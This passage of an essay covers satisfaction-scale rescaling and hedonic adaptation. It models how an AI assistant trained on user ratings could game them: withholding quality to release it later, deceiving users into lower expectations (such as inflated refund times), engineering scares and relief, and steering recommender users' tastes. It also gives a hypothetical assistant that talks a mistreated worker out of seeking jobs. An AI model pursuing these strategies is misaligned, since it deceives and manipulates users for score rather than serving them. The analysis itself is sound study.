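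The psychologist Michael Ross showed how strong such a belief can be by putting students through a study-skills course that didn't improve their skills. Students who rated themselves 6 out of 10 afterwards remembered having been a 4 at the start, because they assumed that the course must have worked. Americans who believed in progress could have underrated the past in the same way. Fabian replies that ideas about how a life should progress are also part of how people judge satisfaction, so researchers can't simply treat them as errors.

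Easterlin explained the low remembered scores differently. When someone thinks back five years, they may recall their old salary and flat and work out how satisfied they would be with those today. If so, the low score comes from judging past circumstances by current standards, which is what the treadmill predicts. The pandemic and Ukrainian results don't rule this out, because anyone in Ukraine in 2023 could infer that life had been better in 2018.

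Prati and Senik report that their corrected measure fits people's lives better than raw scores do. In a panel of 990 British people, a set of life events explained 10% to 11% of the yearly changes in the corrected measure, compared with 3% for reported satisfaction. The corrected measure also agreed more closely with whether people said they were more satisfied than a year earlier, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.34 for raw scores. This support is weaker than it looks, because when the whole scale moves, the corrected change is today's score minus the score remembered today, less a constant. People gave both scores in one sitting, so the scores naturally agree with a third answer on the same topic, and someone who had just been promoted could infer that they must be happier now. The German panel provides stronger evidence, because there the corrected measure also predicted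 marriages and births a year later better than raw scores did.

The national trend holds even with a large memory error, but some of the detailed results, including the claim that children make people happier, depend on the size of the memory correction. In the raw scores, the estimated effect of having a child in Germany is −0.15. The standard correction of 0.12 points changes it to +0.20 or +0.05, depending on how the scale moves. With a correction of 0.24 points, both estimates are indistinguishable from zero, and with 0.6 points they are clearly negative.

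Prati and Senik say that raw scores and their corrected series both rest on "implausibly extreme assumptions", because raw scores allow for no rescaling and the corrected series allows for no adaptation. They expect the truth to lie in between, and don't claim to have shown that rescaling is the true explanation. For the United States, a result in between still means some rise in satisfaction.

### Tests that don't use memory

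Harrison tests whether people have stretched the satisfaction scale by assuming that life events matter as much to them as they used to. If each point now covers a wider range of satisfaction, the same job loss should lower reported satisfaction by fewer points. Harrison followed five events in the German panel from 1991 to 2022, using about 650,000 observations. On average, their effects on reported satisfaction shrank by about 35%. The first-year drop from unemployment, for example, shrank from about 0.6 points to 0.3. If the assumption holds, the scale has stretched by a factor of 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5, and today's average of 7.4 would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

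The test's main weakness is its assumption that life events affect wellbeing as much as they used to. Moving in with a partner may mean less than it did in 1991, and losing a job may hurt less for someone with better support. Harrison adjusted for age and for how common each event was, and the decline remained. But if people had stretched the rating scale so that each point covered a larger change in wellbeing, all the effects should have shrunk, and those of separation and a partner's death showed no clear change. The estimate for bereavement ranges from a 37% fall to a 72% rise, which is too imprecise to show whether its effect shrank. The test also can't detect a shift that raises or lowers all ratings by the same amount, because the differences between ratings stay the same.

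Another test is whether people's ratings predict what they do next. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from several countries. They found that the lower people rated their feelings, the more likely they were to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood soon afterwards, or to go to hospital. The relationship was close to linear. So the ratings contain real information about feelings, even though the scale has no defined units.

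If people now grade more harshly, a low score should presumably be a weaker sign that they are about to leave a job or a marriage. An informal analysis of job exits, divorces and hospital visits between about 1990 and 2022 found that their link to scores had not weakened and may have become slightly stronger. Its author first took this as evidence against rescaling but later withdrew that interpretation.

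The critics' main point was that rescaling does not always weaken the link between reported satisfaction and quitting. Suppose the chance of quitting falls by 1 percentage point for each point of felt satisfaction. If people stretch the scale so that each reported point covers two felt points, the link becomes stronger, because the chance of quitting now falls by 2 percentage points per reported point.

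Now suppose instead that the chance of quitting is 60% divided by felt satisfaction. Before any change of scale, people who report 5 and 6 have quitting rates of 12% and 10%, a gap of 2 points. After the same stretch, people who give the same reports feel 10 and 12, so their rates are 6% and 5%, a gap of 1 point. A stretch can therefore strengthen or weaken the link between reported satisfaction and quitting, depending on the shape of the curve. A shift leaves a straight line's slope unchanged but flattens this curve, so a stable link is at most mild evidence against a shift.

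Leaving a marriage or a job has also become easier. Divorce carries less stigma than in 1990, and changing jobs is more common, so people may leave at a level of dissatisfaction they would once have tolerated. If the alternatives have also improved, a person can be happier in their job than before and just as likely to quit. The psychometrician Roger Millsap raised a more basic problem in 1997. He showed that when two groups differ in their true average, a test that predicts behaviour equally well in both usually measures them differently. So if people really are happier than in 1990, an unchanged link between their ratings and their behaviour could be a sign of rescaling.

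Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger compared people's life satisfaction with their moods. They reasoned that rescaling should affect how people judge their life as a whole but not how they report feeling at the moment. They found that life circumstances had similar effects on both and concluded that there was little evidence of rescaling. A product team can easily make a similar comparison by asking users about frustration during a session as well as overall satisfaction. If overall ratings fall back while frustration stays low, harsher grading becomes a more plausible explanation.

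### Vignettes, calibration questions and interviews

Other methods try to measure how people use the scale. Researchers ask respondents to rate an anchoring vignette, which is a short description of an imaginary person's life. If one group gives the same vignette a 6 and another gives it an 8, researchers take the first group to be harsher graders and raise that group's ratings of their own lives. Fabian cites a study of ten European countries in which Denmark fell from first place to fifth after such an adjustment. In another study, a gap in income satisfaction between Americans and the Dutch disappeared.

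Vignettes work only if respondents understand the description of a stranger's life in the same way and rate that life by the standard they use for their own. A wealthy reader may picture a harder life than a poor reader does from the same few sentences. Repeating the same vignettes for years could track changes in how people use the scale, but few long-running surveys include them.

Calibration questions ask people to rate something researchers can measure, such as the brightness of a light, rather than imaginary lives. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues use them to correct for differences in how people use satisfaction scales. In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), a public review of that work, Kaiser called it a "major methodological innovation". The questions can identify someone who avoids the ends of every scale, but they are less suited to identifying someone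 who has raised their idea of a good life and still judges light as before. Benjamin and colleagues also compare different people at one time, whereas a designer watching a rating drift needs to compare the same people at different times.

Medical researchers have used memory for this purpose since the late 1970s, with a method called the then-test. After treatment, patients rate both their current health and their health before treatment, and researchers compare the second rating with the one patients gave before treatment. A 2006 review of 19 studies found that changes in patients' standards were common, went in both directions and were mostly small. Prati and Senik's method is similar to the then-test, so the same doubts about memory apply. A control group helps, because untreated patients should misremember about as much as treated ones.

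Kaiser's own 2022 study relied less on memory because it used a question about whether people felt more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year earlier. According to Harrison, most of the estimated effects of life circumstances on satisfaction stayed about the same size after Kaiser's correction, even under strong assumptions. That is reassuring for comparisons over a year or two, but small yearly changes in standards can add up over fifty years.

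To help separate a changed use of the scale from forgetting, Fabian asked 278 students and 1,050 other Australians to draw a line showing their satisfaction over the past ten years, and to give a score for today and the score they would have given ten years ago. The line puts the whole decade on one scale, while each score is meant to reflect how the person graded at the time. Someone whose line climbs five points but whose two scores are identical has probably changed how they use the scale. Poor memory is a less convincing explanation because the line and the old score come from the same memory. By a loose definition, about 12% of respondents showed this kind of mismatch, and Fabian accepts that many of their answers were reasonable. The method also relies on people remembering how strictly they used to grade.

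A cognitive interview asks people to explain aloud how they arrived at a number. In an example Fabian quotes, a man starting chemotherapy said it limited his hobbies "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could not garden at all, but answered "a little", because he was now reading. The two answers alone look like a recovery, but his explanation suggests that he had replaced one hobby with another. An interviewer could then ask whether he enjoyed reading as much. Interviews are too slow to correct millions of ratings, but a company could use twenty of them to check whether its users still mean the same thing by a 7.

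People can report some of the changes in how they use the scale. Of the Americans in Prati and Senik's online panel, 42% said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, 20% said it had fallen, and 38% saw no change. Older people were less likely to report any change, so a single correction for all users would be too large for some and too small for others.

All of these methods assume that the steps of the scale are about equally far apart. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tested this in experiments and found only mild departures from equal spacing. Even so, they estimate that departures of a plausible size could reverse the sign of about a quarter of the wellbeing results in leading economics journals. They rightly treat changes in the scale over time as a separate problem, because the steps can stay evenly spaced while each comes to represent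 a larger difference in wellbeing.

### Opposite decisions from the same scores

Prati and Senik recommend asking about satisfaction a year ago in every yearly survey, right after the question about current satisfaction, and asking about satisfaction two weeks ago at least once. The paperwork company could do the same. Suppose that in the second January, users who have had the assistant since spring rate it 7 and remember their spring satisfaction as 7.1, though they rated it 8.5 at the time. After the memory correction, the scale has shifted by about 1.3 points. Their 7 today equals about 8.3 on the spring scale, so almost none of the improvement has faded.

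If users remember spring as 8.4, their use of the scale has hardly changed and the fall to 7 is probably real. This answer is more informative than a low one because rescaling can't easily explain it. A low answer could come from rescaling, but also from users judging last spring's service by today's standards, as Easterlin suggested.

The company would act differently in each case. If satisfaction has faded, another round of accuracy improvements will probably raise it for only a few months, and the money may do more good on something users don't get used to. If users have only started rating more strictly, the spring upgrade is still worth nearly as much to them as when it was new, and further improvements would also be worth making, even if the average rating stays at 7.

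Governments also have to decide whether a stable score reflects adaptation or a changed use of the scale, and more is at stake in their decisions. British guidance encourages officials to assess the costs and benefits of policies by their effect on life satisfaction. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* criticises the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, for comparing charities by satisfaction scores without correcting for changes in the scale. If the Ukrainian scores are taken at face value, five years that included a full-scale invasion did not lower the average person's life satisfaction, and aid would have no loss to make up. If people changed how they used the scale, they lost between 1.4 and 2 points on a ten-point ladder, and a programme that restored half of that would be one of the most valuable a government could fund, even if the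 reported average never moved.

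## What an optimizer does when the reference point moves

Suppose the paperwork company has found out why its average rating slid back to 7. The company can use the reason to decide what to work on next, but it makes no difference to an assistant that learns from the ratings. Adaptation and rescaling can produce the same scores, so training on those scores rewards the same behaviour either way. In both cases, the score depends on the gap between what users get and what they are used to, and an assistant can influence both.

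### A model with one good

Let c be the quality of service that users get in a month, r the quality they are used to (their reference point), and s their satisfaction:

s(t) = c(t) − r(t)

r(t+1) = r(t) + a × s(t)

The second line is Helson's adaptation-level model again, with a as the fraction of the gap that closes each month. It also means that s(t) = [r(t+1) − r(t)] / a, so each month's satisfaction is proportional to how far the reference point moves. Adding up the months cancels every reference point except the first and the last:

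Total satisfaction = (final r − starting r) / a

The final r is the reference point after the last month. An optimizer that maximises this total and weights all months equally therefore scores higher when people start low and end high.

Suppose a = 0.5, users are accustomed to a quality of 5 at the start, and the company can provide a total of 20 units of quality over four months, perhaps as computing time for double-checking forms. The table compares some ways of dividing them across the months. The last column counts each point of dissatisfaction double, because people are usually more sensitive to a loss than to an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion.

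| Quality each month | Satisfaction each month | Total | Total with losses doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | −5, −2.5, +8.75, +4.375 | +5.625 | −1.875 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | +5, +2.5, −8.75, −4.375 | −5.625 | −18.75 |
| 4, 4.5, 4.5, 7 | −1, 0, 0, +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 0, 2.5, 2.5, 15 | −5, 0, 0, +12.5 | +7.5 | +2.5 |

A unit of quality in the last month adds a full point to the total. In the first month it adds only an eighth of a point, because it raises the reference point and makes the next three months feel worse. That is still a gain, so withholding quality doesn't help by itself. It helps only if the assistant can save what it withholds and use it later, as it can with computing time or a queue of finished features.

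The gain also depends on when the scoring stops. By the end of the 0, 0, 10, 10 schedule, users have adapted to about 7.8. If they go back to 5 from the fifth month on, their disappointment over the following months adds up to −5.625, which cancels the whole gain. A company that reviews the assistant every four months would credit it with the gain in one review and see an unexplained slump in the next.

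When losses count double, the schedule 0, 0, 10, 10 scores worse than an even schedule, but the assistant can still beat the even schedule by holding back less. On the schedule 4, 4.5, 4.5, 7, users get one unit less than their reference point in the first month, which lowers the reference point to 4.5. The assistant can then keep them at neutral for the next two months with half a unit less per month than before. In the last month, users get 2.5 units more than their reference point, and this gain of 2.5 points exceeds the 2 points lost in the first month.

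Over T months, each point of disappointment at the start produces 1 + a(T − 1) points of satisfaction at the end. The optimizer therefore gains by holding back whenever the weight people give losses relative to gains is below that number. The threshold is 2.5 for four months and 6.5 for twelve. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) uses an average weight of 1.7, taken from an experiment on gambling. At that weight, loss aversion wouldn't stop even the four-month optimizer from holding back, and it protects people less as the planning period gets longer.

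An optimizer that gives later months less weight does the opposite. If each month counts for 70% as much as the one before, the sequence 10, 10, 0, 0 scores about +1 and the sequence 0, 0, 10, 10 scores about −1. Such a system would impress new users and then let the service decline, because the later disappointment counts for less.

### Ways to raise the score

Holding back can look like an ordinary product decision, such as shipping a finished fix in March instead of January so that the quarter ends well. Lowering expectations takes fewer resources. If the assistant persuades users to expect a quality of 3 at the start and then delivers 5 every month, they feel +2, +1, +0.5 and +0.25, a total of 3.75. To get the same total from users who expect 5, the company would have to deliver 7 every month, or 8 more units of quality over the four months. The assistant could lower expectations by telling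 people that a refund usually takes ten weeks when six is normal.

Lowering quality and then restoring it gains nothing if the company counts how users feel in every month. Suppose quality alternates between 0 and 10. Once the cycle settles, users feel −6.7 in each bad month and +6.7 in each good one. But many products ask for a rating only when a task is complete. If ratings come only from the good months, they average +6.7, compared with 0 for a steady quality of 5 that costs the same. An assistant that let a tax deadline come alarmingly close before filing the return would be using this strategy.

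Novelty raises satisfaction because users have not yet adapted to the new feature. With a = 0.5, a new feature worth 5 units a month yields 10 points of satisfaction in total before it feels normal. Withdrawing it would lower satisfaction by the same total if users missed it, so an optimizer does best with features that users enjoy at first but won't miss once they are withdrawn.

The last strategy is to escalate. Keeping satisfaction at a constant level g raises the reference point by a × g every month, so quality has to rise by the same amount. To keep users one point above neutral, the assistant must deliver 6 in the first month, 6.5 in the second and 11.5 by the twelfth. If the company then runs out of money and quality returns to 5, users' satisfaction over the following months adds up to −12, which cancels everything they gained during the year.

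### Which strategies need foresight

A system that maximises only the current month's satisfaction spends all 20 units at once. It scores +15 in the first month but about −6.9 over four months, the worst possible total. It would hold units back only if its score also covered later months.

This doesn't require a system that models adaptation, though. Suppose the company tries ten versions of the assistant on different groups of users and keeps the one with the best average over the last month of the quarter. It will tend to pick a version that happened to improve late, even if nobody at the company has thought about reference points. Reinforcement learning over long sequences of sessions could find the same pattern by trial and error, given enough data.

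Lowering expectations requires no long-term plan, because it raises ratings within a single session. If the assistant sometimes calls a case difficult before solving it, and users rate those sessions higher, training on session ratings will make the remark more common. The same training can favour novelty, or a small scare followed by relief in the same conversation. Escalation doesn't require a plan either. The same quality gets a lower score than it did a month ago, and the system only has to respond to that drop.

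Training on single sessions removes a system's incentive to hold back, but not its incentive to lower users' expectations through what it says. Alignment researchers formally model such incentives to influence people, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that unconstrained optimization ignores how a system's actions shape people's later preferences.

### Whether people want things to improve

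People often choose improving sequences for themselves, so an assistant that saves the best for last may be doing what its users would ask for. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard students about a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant. Of those who preferred it to dinner at a local Greek restaurant, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But when they were offered both dinners, 57% chose to have the French one second.

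The effect depends on people seeing the events as a series. Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an abrasive aunt who cooks badly and another with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% chose to see the aunt first, but only 52% did when the visits were half a year apart. Someone who uses the paperwork assistant twice a year may therefore not particularly want the second session to be better than the first.

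Loewenstein and Prelec consider several explanations for why people prefer improving sequences. One is adaptation combined with loss aversion, in which people get used to what they have and then experience an improving sequence as repeated gains and a declining one as repeated losses. People may also enjoy looking forward to something good, or want to get something bad over with. Someone who prefers a rising salary may just dislike the look of a decline, without predicting how each year will feel. In that case, the preference is poor evidence about satisfaction.

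People also like good things spread out. In another question, 88% of 51 museum visitors preferred a French dinner on the third of five weekends to one on the first, with dinners at home on the other weekends. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 49% still chose the third. Loewenstein and Prelec's formula for such choices takes the total value of the sequence, adds a bonus for improvement and subtracts a penalty for unevenness. For the visitors who moved the French dinner to the first weekend, the penalty must outweigh the bonus. If they felt the same way about paperwork, they would rank an even spending schedule above every improving one in the table.

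An assistant that maximises satisfaction ratings could impose a schedule that about half its users would have rejected if asked beforehand.

### Why evolution might build a moving reference point

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as an instrument for comparing options. The brain can produce only so much pleasure or misery, and people can't detect very small differences in happiness. A hunter-gatherer deciding where to look for fruit therefore needs happiness to be most sensitive around the amount of fruit they could realistically find that day.

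In the simplest version of the model, evolution therefore makes happiness switch from low to high at a single point, the haul the person could expect from the best action. When the trees become fuller, that point has to move up, or every option would feel equally good and the person could no longer tell them apart. Past hauls help to predict the next one, so the reference point follows past results, much as r follows c. It also depends on other people's hauls, because they show whether it was a good day for everyone.

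This theory implies that average happiness is the same at every level of success and that only luck changes it. That is too strong, given the lasting effects of unemployment and lottery wealth. But the theory explains why maximising happiness ratings could go wrong even if people report their feelings perfectly. On this view, feelings evolved to help people choose between the options in front of them, so a high rating is weak evidence that those options are good.

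Rayo and Becker also ask whether a person could become happier by deliberately doing badly now to expect less later. This can work under some conditions if the reference point follows past results mechanically, but not if it is an informed forecast, because the person knows they could have done better. They apply the same distinction to a tax policy that makes incomes rise over a lifetime. The policy might raise long-term happiness in the mechanical case, but informed people would come to expect the rise.

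The paperwork assistant faces the same problem. Users who notice that every quarter ends with a burst of improvements will start to expect one, and it will no longer surprise them enough to make up for the two bad months before it.

### Happiness and surprise

The small model implies that satisfaction follows the difference between what happens and what people are used to. In 2014 the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested a related idea with 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50–50 gamble, and every two or three rounds they rated how happy they were at that moment.

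*Between Pleasure and Contentment* reproduces the equation the researchers fitted. The equation is a weighted sum of recent sure rewards, the expected values of recent gambles, and recent reward prediction errors, which are the differences between the outcomes and what the player expected. Older rounds count for less. Daswani and Leike give the weights as 0.52 for sure rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors.

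The weight on expected values is positive, so looking forward to a good gamble also makes people happier. If an assistant lowered a player's expectation of a gamble by one unit, the player's happiness would fall by 0.35 from the lower expectation and rise by 0.8 from the better surprise. The net gain would be 0.45, a little over half the gain from the surprise alone.

Daswani and Leike reanalysed the data and found that the evidence that happiness depends on surprise is weaker than it looks. Rutledge's equation had an average correlation of 0.60 with players' ratings, compared with 0.59 for a rule in which happiness depends only on recent winnings. The average expected reward in the game was close to zero, so a win was nearly always also a pleasant surprise, and the two explanations were hard to separate.

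Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the effects of learning and reward. Their 75 participants bet on races between two cars, and the prize for each car was random and unrelated to its chance of winning. How surprising a win was, given the player's estimate of the odds, predicted happiness better than surprises in the number of points did. Players had to learn the odds to bet well, but the size of one prize did not help them predict the next. If that holds outside the laboratory, giving people ever larger treats is a poor way to keep them happy, and surprising them about something that matters for their later decisions works better.

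The cancellation in the small model also appears in reinforcement learning, where a prediction error measures how much better things turned out than the agent had estimated. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) shows that an agent's expected future prediction errors add up to the true value of what lies ahead minus the agent's estimate of it, as long as the estimate stays fixed. He links this to hedonic adaptation and to the preference for improving sequences. An assistant that maximised a user's pleasant surprises could therefore get the same credit for lowering the user's estimate of their prospects as for improving the prospects themselves.

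Daswani and Leike define an agent's happiness as its prediction error and call its second source "pessimism". They prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. They also construct a case in which a pessimistic agent does worse than a more optimistic one. The pessimistic agent never tries an option that gives a reward of −1 at first but 2 on every later step, so it stays at zero. Similarly, a user who hears that insurance appeals rarely succeed might be delighted by a partial payment, or might never appeal.

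In *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021) gave participants a similar gambling game in which a computer adjusted the size of the surprises in real time, in response to each person's mood. They wanted large mood swings so they could compare theories of how people combine past events. The best-fitting theory gave early outcomes more weight than recent ones, because each early outcome stays in the running average that people use as their expectation. If a bad start has a lasting effect on mood, holding back does more harm than the small model predicts.

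Conversations with a chatbot seem to fit parts of both accounts. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 Americans each had three conversations of about five minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4, while another 193 wrote about the same topics for a minute each. The chatbot group was happier afterwards than the writing group on nine of twelve topics, and the difference was largest for unhappy topics such as depression.

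The researchers had GPT-4 score the tone of each message and compared it with an expected tone, which was neutral for a person's first message and the tone of that first message for later ones. The first difference had a weight of 2.20 and the last 0.97, while those in between had a smaller and uncertain weight. On unhappy topics, people's tone started low and rose towards the chatbot's, which was usually more positive. But since the opening counted for more than twice as much as the ending, steering someone into a sad topic to cheer them up would probably lower the final rating.

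Heffner and colleagues don't establish that surprise caused the happiness, because the tone of a person's messages partly expresses how happy they already are. They also don't show whether the benefit lasts. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long study in which a relationship-seeking AI became less appealing over time but was rated no less helpful.

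### Recommenders that move their users

In all of these models, people's standards change but their tastes stay the same. Curmei and colleagues simulate recommender systems whose users' tastes change too. They represent each user's tastes and each item of content as a vector, a list of numbers for qualities such as topic or genre. A user's rating of an item is the dot product of the two vectors plus some noise, so it is high when the vectors point the same way.

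They then compare three rules for how tastes change. Under mere exposure, tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows. For example, a user with tastes (1, 0) would give an item at (0, 1) a rating of 0. If the fraction is 0.1, seeing the item once moves the user's tastes to (0.9, 0.1) and raises the rating to 0.1. If tastes change only through hedonic adaptation, a recommender can't exploit the change, because users drift back to the same tastes whatever it shows them.

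The third rule, operant conditioning, is closer to the small model. A user's tastes move towards an item they like more than their recent average and away from one they like less. If a recommender always shows the top-rated item, the user likes it more and more until their expectations rise to match. A slightly disappointing showing then turns them against it, and they eventually lose interest in everything. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings, so the prediction may count against their version of the rule.

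Curmei and colleagues' most striking simulation models the mere-exposure effect. The standard system is a softmax recommender, which favours items with high predicted ratings but sometimes shows others. When tastes are fixed, it gives the best possible trade-off between engagement, meaning the average rating, and diversity, meaning how evenly the user's viewing is spread across items. They then restrict the recommender to items that lie in the direction the user's estimated tastes last moved.

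This "persistent" recommender does worse than the standard one when users' tastes are fixed, but beats it on both engagement and diversity when tastes move. It pulls users' tastes around in a circle, so they see many kinds of content and like each kind when they get to it. A company that compared the two systems on these metrics would pick the one that interferes more with its users. Curmei and colleagues call this "arguably" undesirable, since the system raises diversity by deliberately changing what people want.

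The persistent rule was written by hand and tested on simulated users with two-dimensional tastes. The result shows that a higher-scoring policy of this kind can exist, but training might not find it, and real tastes may not move that way. Still, adding a diversity target to an engagement target may not prevent manipulation, because in this simulation both targets reward manipulation.

### What the small model leaves out

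Satisfaction in the small model is linear, so a surprise of 12.5 points counts 12.5 times as much as a surprise of one point. If satisfaction has a ceiling, a large surprise at the end is wasted. In Rayo and Becker's step version, meeting expectations already gives full happiness. Spending evenly would then give users four good months, while holding back would make one of them bad. Real users' response probably lies somewhere between a line and a step, so an optimizer serving them would do better with frequent small improvements than with one big one.

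The model also has only one good, and with several, the same formula can favour something better than manipulation. A permanent improvement of one unit yields 1/a points in the long run, which is 2 points if a = 0.5 but 20 points if a = 0.05. An optimizer with a long enough horizon would prioritize whatever users are slowest to take for granted, perhaps free evenings rather than a friendlier tone.

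The scores for all the schedules are based on a known, constant rate of adaptation. With a = 0.1, the total for 0, 0, 10, 10 falls from +5.6 to +1.8, because users' standards drop only slightly in two months. The rate may also differ by direction, since people seem to adjust faster to gains than to losses. If the reference point falls by only a quarter of the gap but rises by half, the same schedule scores about +2.0. An optimizer with a wrong estimate of the rate could make users miserable for two months and then give them an improvement that doesn't make up for it.

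Anticipation is also missing. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* proposes that a pleasant surprise makes waiting for the reward more enjoyable. A system might therefore gain by announcing an improvement some time before delivering it.

Unlike the Russian émigrés of 1917, users in the model soon forget having gone without, because half of any comparison with the past fades each month. Real users might also find out that the assistant could have filled in their forms correctly in January but held back so that it could improve in March. They would have good reason to be angry, but c − r would measure only their pleasant surprise at the improvement.

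## Deciding whether contentment with less counts as wellbeing

In the small model, lowering people's expectations raised their satisfaction just as improving the service did. Friends, carers and rehabilitation clinics often lower expectations to help people settle into lives they would not have chosen, so the result doesn't show that an assistant should never do so.

Two hypothetical users' life satisfaction has dropped from 7 to 4. One is a carpenter who permanently lost the use of his legs in a fall. Over a year of conversations, an assistant helps him stop comparing each day with the days before the fall, and he takes up carving at a bench he can reach from his wheelchair. The other works in a hotel laundry, where the manager screams at her and leaves overtime off her pay. Her assistant suggests that the manager is under a lot of pressure and that she would feel better if she stopped reading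 job adverts. A year later, both report a 7. Both feel better, rather than just using the scale differently.

Most people would thank the first assistant and switch off the second, but the ratings give no reason to treat them differently.

### Sour grapes and low expectations

The political theorist Jon Elster modelled adaptive preferences on the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, explains that on accounts like Elster's, adaptive preferences are faulty because of how they form. The fox doesn't notice that failing to reach the grapes changed his mind, and his new opinion may clash with his other beliefs about fruit. If he had admitted that the grapes were out of reach and deliberately learned to like a fruit he could reach, his new preference would not be adaptive in this sense.

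This test seems to separate the two users, because the carpenter knows why he took up carving, while the laundry worker may believe she lost interest in the adverts because the jobs were no good. But many injured people adjust without noticing, and a worker can deliberately decide to stop caring how her manager treats her.

Nussbaum objects that unconscious adjustment is often harmless. Most adults who dreamed as children of being the world's best opera singer have stopped wanting it, and it hardly matters whether they noticed the change. She thinks the problem is what people come to prefer. She and Sen judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum thinks everyone should have certain central capabilities, including nourishment, bodily health and practical reason.

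Begon quotes Nussbaum on educational videos that an Indian organisation for self-employed women made to widen women's sense of their options. Nussbaum argues that nobody would call the videos progress if they had taught women to hide in the house all day or to believe they were made for physical abuse. She thinks the videos are good because they move preferences towards self-respect and economic independence. So when a society decides what people are entitled to, she would ignore a habitual preference for going without something on her list of central capabilities, but count an equally habitual preference for having it.

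Sen's best-known example comes from a survey in India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. They were used to eating last and expected little. A health service that went by complaints, or an AI system that directed its effort to the least satisfied users, would have helped the men first.

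Nussbaum's test rules out the laundry worker's contentment, but it may rule out the carpenter's too. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a capability theorist has to treat a physical disability as the lack of a basic good, and a preference for a disabled life as a preference for something worse. Begon points out a risk of circularity, since Nussbaum hopes to settle the list by agreement among people whose preferences are reliable, but counts preferences as reliable only if they favour what is on the list. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, adds that Nussbaum relies on the idea of adaptive preferences without giving a clear account of it.

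### Taking contented people at their word

A hedonist about wellbeing doesn't need such a list. If the laundry worker feels calm, her calm is as good for her as the carpenter's is for him, regardless of how each of them came to feel it. The hedonist can still condemn her assistant if she would have been happier in another job, or if her silence exposes her co-workers to more screaming. But if she would have felt no better elsewhere and nobody else suffers, the hedonist must accept that the assistant did not harm her.

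That is hard to believe, but there is some case for it. Klausen and colleagues consider a parent whose child is in pain and hardship. The parent would hope that the child could remain fairly unaffected, but would still pity the child for being in that condition. For a whole population, people may prefer that sufferers stay upset enough to demand change. Klausen and colleagues suspect that this preference is about consequences, which leaves open whether calm is good for the sufferers themselves.

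Barnes defends adapted satisfaction on different grounds. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, she argues that physical disability by itself makes a life neither better nor worse, though it can do either in combination with other things, and some of its effects would be harmful even in a fair society. Many disabled people say they value being disabled, and critics dismiss this as an adaptive preference. Barnes calls the dismissal testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word less credit because of prejudice.

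Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, sets out two of Barnes's arguments against dismissing disabled people's contentment as an adaptive preference. The first is that calling the preference adaptive in Nussbaum's sense assumes that disability is worse, which is the point in dispute. The second is that the same reasoning could discredit gay people who say they are happy being gay. In *Confessions of a Bitter Cripple*, Barnes (2015) writes that when she is angry about what philosophers say about disabled people, listeners mistake her anger for grief over her disability. If listeners treat contentment as only adaptation and anger as only grief, nothing a disabled person reports can count against the view that disability is a misfortune.

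Barnes can reject some reports of contentment. As Marsh notes, she can discount what hostages with Stockholm syndrome say about their captors, because there are independent reasons to think their condition makes them unreliable. For the laundry worker, the independent evidence would be a year of conversations in which her assistant talked her out of looking for work. A developer could find those conversations in the logs without first deciding how bad the worker's life is.

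Marsh is sympathetic to Barnes but thinks her arguments support some claims better than others. Someone who says "I value being disabled" is the best authority on that. But someone blind from birth who says blindness has not made them worse off is comparing their life with one they have never had, and so is a sighted person who says being blind would be worse. Disabled people also disagree with one another. Marsh cites Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes her bones break easily and who says she hates the disability but not her life. In a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed but conscious, 58% did not want to be resuscitated after a cardiac arrest, yet the survey's title refers to a "happy majority".

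Marsh's strongest reply to the sceptics is that healthy people adapt too. They get used to wealth and long life, and to disappointment and loss, so anyone who discounts disabled people's satisfaction because adaptation produced it should discount everyone's. Stramondo, in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, likewise argues that neither of the two main accounts of adaptive preference, one based on autonomy and the other on wellbeing, supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their lives.

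None of this means the carpenter was wrong to grieve. Carter notes in *Minority Minds* that, on Barnes's view, acquiring a disability can be a genuine loss when it frustrates someone's plans, and that some people experience it as a gain. Barnes also limits her claim to physical disabilities, so a designer can't simply extend it to depression or dementia.

### Reasonable acceptance of unfair conditions

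The philosopher Serene Khader also narrows the range of suspect adaptations. According to Begon, Khader argues that widows like those in Sen's example may have responded rationally to circumstances that were unlikely to change. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may care more about them than about herself, or may be counting on them to look after her when she is old, and in neither case is she fooling herself as the fox did.

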